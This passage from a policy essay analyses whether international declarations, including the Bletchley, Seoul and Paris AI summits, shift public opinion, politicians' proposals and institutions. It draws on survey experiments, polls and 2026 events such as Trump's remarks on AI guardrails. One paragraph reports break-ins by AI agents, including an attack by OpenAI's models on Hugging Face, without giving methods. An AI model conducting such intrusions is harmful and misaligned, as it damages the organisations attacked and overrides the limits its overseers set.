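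People were less willing to support the deeper cut when the government had pledged a 10% cut than when it had promised nothing, apparently because 10% seemed enough. Drafters who praise voluntary testing of AI models in a statement might weaken support for compulsory testing in the same way, though nobody seems to have run that experiment.

A real pledge would probably have smaller effects. Respondents who read about a pledge also read whether each policy would honour or violate it, and voters seldom get such clear information. The other respondents read that their government had publicly refused to join, so part of the difference between the groups may come from that refusal rather than the pledge. Cost still mattered. When the 25% cut cost $128 a month, only 45% preferred it to the 10% cut, even with the pledge.

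Because the agreement has no penalties, much of its effect depends on whether foreign criticism affects voters. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz told each of 2,884 Americans that the United States had pledged to cut emissions by 25% and then had done nothing, cut them by 5%, or kept its promise. Half of them also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed. The criticism lowered approval from 64% to 42% when the government had made the 5% cut. It had almost no effect when the government had done nothing (17% without criticism, 16% with it) or kept its promise (73% and 70%).

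An apology reduced that loss from 22 points to 8, while a defiant reply did little to reduce it. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. So Americans might still take some notice if China accused them of breaking a promise on AI, although "other countries" implies much less hostility than "rivals".

*Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* seems to contradict this. In this survey experiment about joining an imaginary ban on explosive weapons, praise from other countries raised support for joining, but shaming did not. However, its respondents were deciding whether their country should make a promise, while Tingley and Tomz asked about a promise it had already made. Foreign criticism may work mainly when critics can cite an existing commitment.

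Two other studies examine how people respond to what foreign governments do. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. Foreign pledges raised support for ambitious policy only if they were unconditional. So a Chinese offer to hold back a dangerous AI model if the United States did the same might persuade fewer Americans than an unconditional Chinese commitment. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* reports an experiment in China and the United States, with about 3,000 people in each country. Learning that other countries had failed to meet their commitments was unlikely to turn people against the agreement. Both results may be weaker for AI, because a country that holds back alone may fear that its rival will gain a military advantage,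 which is not usually a concern when cutting emissions.

These experiments all gave participants information, whereas *The Appeasement Effect of a UN Climate Summit on the German Public* (Brüggemann, De Silva-Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 1,121 Germans about the real summit two weeks before it, during it and four weeks after it. Most noticed some coverage at least once a week, but almost 70% never talked about the summit, looked for information or commented online.

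| Share of respondents who | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| knew the summit's main objective | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| thought a global agreement would be effective | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| wanted Germany to play a leading role | 61% | 56% | 56% |
| intended to become politically engaged | 28% | 24% | 27% |

Brüggemann and colleagues conclude that the summit had a modest "appeasing" effect. People seemed satisfied that governments had reached a deal and felt less need for Germany, or themselves, to do more. This is the best evidence that a successful summit can lead people to think nothing more needs to be done.

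The timing fits only part of that explanation. Confidence in a global agreement rose mostly after the summit, which is consistent with the deal causing it. But support for German leadership had already fallen by the second survey, during the negotiations, so relief at the final deal can't be the reason. The study also had no comparison group, and Germany was taking in very large numbers of refugees that autumn, which might have made people less keen on their country leading anything.

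German attention to climate change did rise later. *Public opinion at a tipping point*, by Mahl, Brüggemann and colleagues, compared opinion during three climate summits and linked the rise to heat waves, warnings from scientists, activism and the political debates that followed.

### The nuclear ban treaty

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, after negotiations that the nuclear powers boycotted. According to The Strategist's *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* (2017), the treaty was mainly meant to stigmatise the weapons and so press those powers to disarm. Most Americans liked the idea when pollsters described it, but the US government campaigned against it. The treaty is therefore a useful comparison for statements with public support but powerful opponents.

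Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested how the government's opposition to the treaty affected the views of 1,219 Americans. Some respondents read one of three official arguments against the treaty, and others read a group cue, a message about other people's views. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis on the original data and found no major coding errors. In their reanalysis, each message reduced support for joining the treaty.

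| Message | Fall in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The treaty is hard to enforce and verify | 19.1 |
| The country needs nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | 17.0 |
| Other people oppose the treaty | 10.4 |
| The treaty undermines the older Non-Proliferation Treaty | 8.4 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. The two strongest arguments clearly worked, but the data can't show which worked better. The effect of the weakest message falls just short of the usual standard for significance. Daarstad and colleagues also report that support for the treaty rose by 2.9 points among men who read this message, but that increase could easily be chance.

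None of the messages had much effect on people's broader opposition to nuclear weapons. Respondents could still want a world without these weapons while deciding that this treaty was a bad way to get there. An AI statement is likely to face the same attack. A promise to hold back dangerous models would be hard to verify, and opponents could say so without denying that the models are dangerous.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) describes a similar experiment in Japan, where neither policy arguments nor social pressure turned the public against the treaty. About 75% of the 1,333 respondents supported it. This is probably because Japanese people have heard about Hiroshima and Nagasaki all their lives, so one more government argument makes little difference. Most people's views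 on AI are newer and probably easier to change, in either direction.

Japan has not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), despite firm public support. In 2021, 71% of the public wanted to join, compared with 28% of the members of parliament who answered the same question, according to APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW*. Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and this evidently matters more to its leaders than public opinion.

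### What compliance scores measure

Supporters of summits sometimes cite high compliance scores as proof that declarations work. The best-known scores come from the G7 and G20 research groups at the University of Toronto. Their analysts select some of a summit declaration's commitments and check what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. If five G7 countries comply fully, one complies partly and one does nothing, the average is 4/7, or about 0.57, which converts to 79% on a scale from 0 to 100%.

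This method carefully checks whether governments did what they promised, and it makes broken promises easier to spot. But the analysts record whether a government acted, not why. A minister who knows that her parliament will pass a testing law in the spring can promise one at a summit in the autumn, and her government will receive the top score even though the promise did not cause the law.

Negotiators can also raise the compliance rate by promising less. Suppose 20 governments promise to study AI risks, and 18 of them do, including 17 that would have done so anyway. Another 20 promise to make testing compulsory by a fixed date, and eight do, including two that would have done so anyway. Compliance is 90% for the first declaration and 40% for the second, but the first changed the policy of one government and the second changed the policies of six. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom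 made a similar argument about treaties in 1996, warning that high compliance may simply mean that governments agreed to do little.

Estimating how many governments would have acted anyway requires other evidence, such as officials' records from before the summit, which can show what a government already planned. Putnam's account of Bonn is more convincing than a score because it traces the arguments inside governments.

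### When a declaration mattered

In more than one case, short, quotable wording helped people use a text. Dissidents quoted the Helsinki clauses, and presidents still quote the sentence from 1985. But critics also need to be able to show that a government has broken its word, and the 1985 sentence gives them almost no way to do that before a nuclear war begins. The Paris pledge was a percentage, and in the experiments it worked best when one policy met it and the alternative did not. An AI statement could combine one memorable sentence about the danger with one commitment that outsiders can check.

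The evidence that declarations need domestic groups to take them up comes mainly from Helsinki. Without Orlov and the Czechoslovak dissidents, the human rights clauses might have remained as harmless as Soviet leaders expected. The German survey is at least consistent with this, since most people who heard about the Paris summit did nothing with the information. But Japan has long had organisations of atomic bomb survivors, which campaign for the ban treaty with the support of most of the public, and the government has still not joined. Domestic groups seem to need another source of pressure, such as the Western governments that took up the dissidents' complaints.

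The effect of scheduled reviews is harder to judge. Helsinki had follow-up meetings, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in Geneva to visit each other's countries, and members of the Paris agreement have to submit new targets every five years. None of the studies compares similar declarations with and without a review, so the evidence that reviews matter comes almost entirely from Helsinki. The reviews there gave dissidents a date to prepare for and Western diplomats an occasion to read out their complaints. A further meeting is not enough by itself, as what happened to the Seoul ministers' aim on risk thresholds shows.

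Geneva, like Bonn, also suggests that declarations have the most effect when some leaders already want the policy, since Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted arms control by 1985. Drafters have little control over what leaders want, but before they start they can find out whether any government wants to go further than it can yet persuade people at home to accept, and write a commitment that would help it persuade them.

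## What the AI statements have changed so far

Researchers have studied the AI statements much less than the Helsinki Final Act or the Paris climate agreement. The easiest effects to find are institutional, such as government bodies that test AI models. Effects on what people believe or what politicians will propose are harder to show, partly because worry about AI was already rising quickly before governments endorsed the first statement.

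### Polls and speeches

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The table shows how many said they were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Americans' concern about AI rose by 14 points in the months before the Bletchley summit, then stayed almost level through the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. The rise coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and with the open letters of spring 2023, so none of the three summits is likely to have had a large effect on Americans' general feelings about AI. But the survey question covers concern about AI in general, so people who fear for their jobs give the same answer as people who fear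 extinction. A summit could have made more people worry about catastrophe without changing these figures.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters, using more suitable questions. Respondents judged the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, including existential ones. They also said whether AI progress should be paused, slowed, maintained or accelerated, and whether companies, governments or international institutions should be responsible for managing the risk. A pollster could repeat these questions before and after a summit, but with only 400 voters each time, a change of less than about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. The 2026 American polls described earlier used different questions, so they can't extend either series.

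Counts of parliamentary speech have a similar problem. According to Stanford University's annual AI Index, mentions of AI in the legislatures it tracks nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, then rose by about another 21% in 2024. These counts include every mention of AI, not just those about catastrophic risk. Most of 2023 also came before the Bletchley declaration, so an annual total can't show what the declaration added.

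Even a count limited to catastrophic risk would need someone to read the passages. In early 2024, a few months after Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, a House of Lords committee reported on large language models. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called fears about threats to human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It added that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out. The committee engaged with the subject but hardly adopted the language of the Bletchley Declaration.

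Some leaders had also used this language before the summit. According to *Big bang, low bar*, people in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament were already discussing existential risk from AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Scientists and company heads had made the claim first, and 28 governments later endorsed a milder version at Bletchley. So the declaration didn't prompt the first politicians to talk about this risk, though it may have made it easier for others to follow.

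### What happens when people read about catastrophic risk

The largest relevant experiments tested news headlines rather than government statements. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) examined whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about problems that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, as critics of summits like Bletchley often argue.

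Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be similar across the three topics.

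The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their average rating on a 1-to-5 scale rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. The third experiment also used a 10-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31. That rise is smaller relative to the length of the scale, and it could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

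The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the first experiment, warnings of catastrophe seemed to make people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

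People in every group considered immediate harms likelier than catastrophe. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two, if they happened, about equally significant. Either they didn't picture anything like mass death when they read about existential risk, or they rated job losses and misinformation so high that the scale left little room above them. A drafter who insists on the word "catastrophic" can't assume that readers will think it describes something much worse than the harms in the statement's next paragraph.

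These results suggest that a joint statement warning of catastrophe would lead some of its readers to take the danger a little more seriously, and that they probably wouldn't stop caring about present harms. But most people never read such statements. The control group also read nothing, so part of the effect could come from reading about AI rather than from the warning. The published article reports only how people rated the risks, although the surveys also included questions on AI policy and a petition for responsible AI development, which would be more relevant to what politicians can propose.

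The same surveys could provide a rough test of the Seoul summit's effect. The summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, between the first survey in February and the third in June, and Americans rated AI's capabilities on the 1-to-5 scale in both. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can compare the two control groups. A change half as large as the effect of five headlines would probably be visible. The test would be rough because participants rated one statement per category in February and several in June, and because companies released new models in between.

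Institutions might be distracted even if individual readers aren't, because ministries have limited staff and summits have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. At the summits, if any topic was displaced, it seems to have been catastrophic risk, since the declarations after Seoul dropped it and turned to access and development.

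A warning can also convince people without getting them to do anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes dangerous, and see no connection to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health or relationships. They work for organisations involved in campaigning and policy, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in finding a message that works. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since people can become more convinced of a danger without acting on it.

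A researcher could better test a joint statement by borrowing the design of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). That study randomly assigned AI experts to read either one of three warnings, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, or a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Including the WIRED article makes the comparison fairer because everyone reads something about AI. The researcher could similarly randomly assign legislative staff to read Bletchley's sentence on catastrophic harm, the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, or an ordinary news story, and compare their responses.

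### Institutions that outlasted the summits

The institutional results are easier to see, but governments had begun several of them before the summits. The table separates what already existed from what the summits probably added.

| Result | What came before | What the summits probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Safety Institute, 2023 | A government taskforce on frontier AI, and a promise of access to three laboratories' models | A permanent institute, sooner than otherwise |
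| America's AI Safety Institute, 2023 | President Biden's executive order, which asked the federal standards agency for guidelines on testing | An occasion to announce it, and perhaps a model to copy |
| The international scientific report | A British proposal from October 2023 | Most of it, since the report needed other governments to nominate experts |
| Further summits | No established series | Most of it |
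| A network of safety institutes, launched in November 2024 | The first institutes, in separate countries | The agreement to work together, endorsed in Seoul |
| Safety frameworks from AI companies | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul | A deadline for the other companies |

The Bletchley Declaration did not create either of the first two AI safety institutes. Sunak announced the British one in a speech on 26 October 2023, before the summit, and the American government announced its own on the summit's first day. Britain wanted to lead on AI safety and would probably have built something permanent anyway. But a summit gives officials a deadline for giving their minister something to announce, and that can help a vague plan get funded.

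The company frameworks are the best example of a deadline having an effect. In Seoul, 16 companies promised that before the Paris summit they would publish documents on how they would handle severe risks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the summit, which strongly suggests that the promise had an effect. However, the companies made this promise in a separate document from the declarations that governments endorsed in Seoul, so it is evidence for the effect of summits with deadlines, not of those declarations.

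Because the institutes have staff and budgets, they can also survive a government that dislikes the word "safety", unlike a paragraph in a declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and four months later the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but both kept testing models.

The US–China incident channel has not reached that stage. In mid-November 2026 the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing people who spoke to Reuters. But the September talks count as an institutional result, because officials from both governments met.

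### From Safety to Action to Impact

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. The host picks the title, so the titles are evidence only of what these three governments wanted to emphasise. But the texts changed in the same direction, and the head of the American delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance outright. If Bletchley had permanently changed what governments could say about catastrophe, at least one later host would probably have found it useful to repeat the word.

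The strongest evidence against a lasting shift is the Carolina Principles, a non-binding joint statement. Ministers from the G20, a group of the largest economies, agreed on it at a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September 2026. It recommends light-touch regulation and calls on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, as Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. All the members endorsed it, including China and Russia, and the United States planned to present it to G20 leaders for formal adoption in December.

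Under the principles, governments should use existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and write new ones for whatever those rules can't address, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. A government that wanted compulsory testing could use this familiar exception to argue that no existing rule covers a model that helps someone make a pathogen. But an opponent of a new testing agency can now quote a text that China and Russia endorsed. In terms of the earlier test, a joint statement could narrow the range of acceptable positions in this way.

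In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. This was the American government's next multilateral statement on AI, and it was not about catastrophe either. VOA reported that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The United States evidently still thinks joint statements are worth negotiating, but mostly to promote growth and compete with China.

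Positions on AI can also change within days. Eastland reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk attended the North Carolina meeting and supported the administration's hands-off approach. Less than two weeks later, both backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the development of frontier AI. A measurement of the range of acceptable positions on either date alone would have been misleading.

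### Trump's guardrails

In mid-September 2026, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that the two of them would create "joint guardrails". These two remarks suggest that he changed his position after a joint announcement, but a fuller list of his remarks that autumn shows a less clear pattern.

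| Date in 2026 | What Trump said | Towards guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 13 September | "we can put guardrails; we can do this and that" | Open, in passing |
| 14 September | A strong and smart president is the only control AI needs | Against |
| September, in a phone call to a conference | The idea of an AI takeover is a "hoax" | Against |
| 26 September | The United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" | Against |
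| 6 November, broadcast on 8 November | "I don't mind guardrails" | Open |
| APEC meeting in Shenzhen | The United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | Against |
| 20 November | "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us" | In favour |

The first remark comes from *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall that approved of Trump's scepticism. Trump made the remark while complaining about "negative voices", and he rejected guardrails in capital letters soon afterwards. Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) reports that this was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for safety rules. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that the phone call was to Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia.

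The table has so few remarks that an apparent trend could easily be due to chance. Three of the seven are open to guardrails, and two of those are among the last three. If the three were placed at random, at least two would fall among the last three in 13 of the 35 possible arrangements, or 37% of the time. The list is incomplete, and the final remark is more definite than the first, but it would be a mistake to describe the remarks as a steady conversion.

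The Shenzhen meeting can't explain why Trump no longer minded guardrails, because his CBS interview came nearly two weeks earlier. CBS taped it on a Friday and broadcast it that Sunday, according to TheWrap's *Trump Grilled on Midterm Losses, His Own Mortality in '60 Minutes' Interview*. The meeting might explain why he called the guardrails "joint" on 20 November, since he needed Xi's agreement, or at least a conversation with Xi, to say so.

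The September agreement with China came early enough to have influenced Trump's November interview, but his own words suggest that it did not. On 26 September, as the two governments were publishing their accounts, he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress", CBS News reported. In the interview he said that China "has no guardrails". If he had softened because China had agreed to restraint, he would have had good reason to mention the agreement. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the first dialogue as taking place while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Officials can apparently do this work whether or not the president supports it in public, so the talks are poor evidence of his views.

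Break-ins by AI agents had alarmed many people by then. The best-known case, an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, happened in July (AP, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Trump rejected guardrails two months later, so that attack alone probably did not change his mind in November. Later disclosures may have added to the pressure.

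The company leaders' warnings have the same problem with timing. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, and by Monday Trump was calling the warnings part of a conspiracy. Trump may have changed his mind later, and Altman had asked for something close to joint guardrails, writing in a post quoted by AP that companies would need the government's help with "international coordination". But Trump didn't credit Altman or Amodei in anything he said in November.

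The midterm elections best fit the timing of Trump's softer stance on AI. On Tuesday 3 November the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate, which CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) called an "extraordinary midterm repudiation". Three days later Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails and was open to working with Democrats on them (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). In the same interview, according to TheWrap, he admitted that his immigration crackdown might be "too tough" and suggested he could work with the new Democratic majorities on legislation. Losing Congress can explain his remarks on both subjects, whereas an AI summit can't explain those on immigration.

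If the election was the main cause, it probably wasn't because voters had demanded protection from catastrophe. Trump blamed the defeat partly on the war in Iran, gasoline prices and dissatisfaction with Israel. The AI concerns AP described before the vote were about data centres, jobs and children's education. Trump's "I don't mind" was also a mild answer when asked whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, and he added that he didn't want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position".

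Technology outages in the United States could have influenced the last remark. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that growing outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. It doesn't attribute the outages to AI or give dates, so it is hard to say whether they also affected the interview. According to the report, Trump gave no details of what the joint guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

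The most likely explanation is that losing Congress made Trump more flexible in general, and the break-ins, outages and warnings made AI a sensible subject to be flexible about. The talks with China then gave him something to announce. The September agreement may have helped with this by establishing a dialogue in which officials could discuss guardrails. This judgement rests on the order of events and a few quotations, and a single official's memoir could overturn it.

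### Verdicts on the four measures

Some American politicians made stricter proposals in autumn 2026, which leaves the question of what prompted them. In mid-September, former Vice President Kamala Harris called for a responsible slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement with China and other countries on dangerous uses and testing standards, according to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*. Her proposal for an oversight body went against the Carolina Principles, which had advised against new regulatory bodies less than two weeks earlier. She spoke after the break-ins and Amodei's essay, but before Trump and Xi's September agreement.

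In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. An essay by Meta's chief AI officer prompted her proposal, which came days after Trump and Xi had met. VOA reported that she shared the essay and asked how many more warnings from leading scientists and engineers lawmakers would need. Her support alone falls far short of the earlier test for an acceptable policy, which required three legislators from each of the two largest parties.

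| Measure | Verdict on the joint statements so far | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private attitudes | No large effect on Americans' general concern about AI, which rose before Bletchley and then stayed level. Smaller effects, or effects on fear of catastrophe in particular, are possible | Moderate for the first claim, low for the rest |
| Perceived norms | Unknown. None of the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi measured was what people thought others believed | No basis for a verdict |
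| Willingness to speak publicly | Probably a small effect at most. Some leaders spoke about extinction before Bletchley, and American politicians in 2026 had more recent prompts | Low |
| Proposals by politicians | No clear case of a joint statement producing a stricter proposal. The Carolina Principles could make new regulators harder to propose, though Harris proposed one anyway | Low to moderate |

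The second row matters most for anyone planning research, because the clearest effects in the Supreme Court studies were on perceived norms. A pollster could cheaply fill part of the gap by asking people, before and after the G20 summit in December, what share of other voters they think want compulsory testing of AI models.
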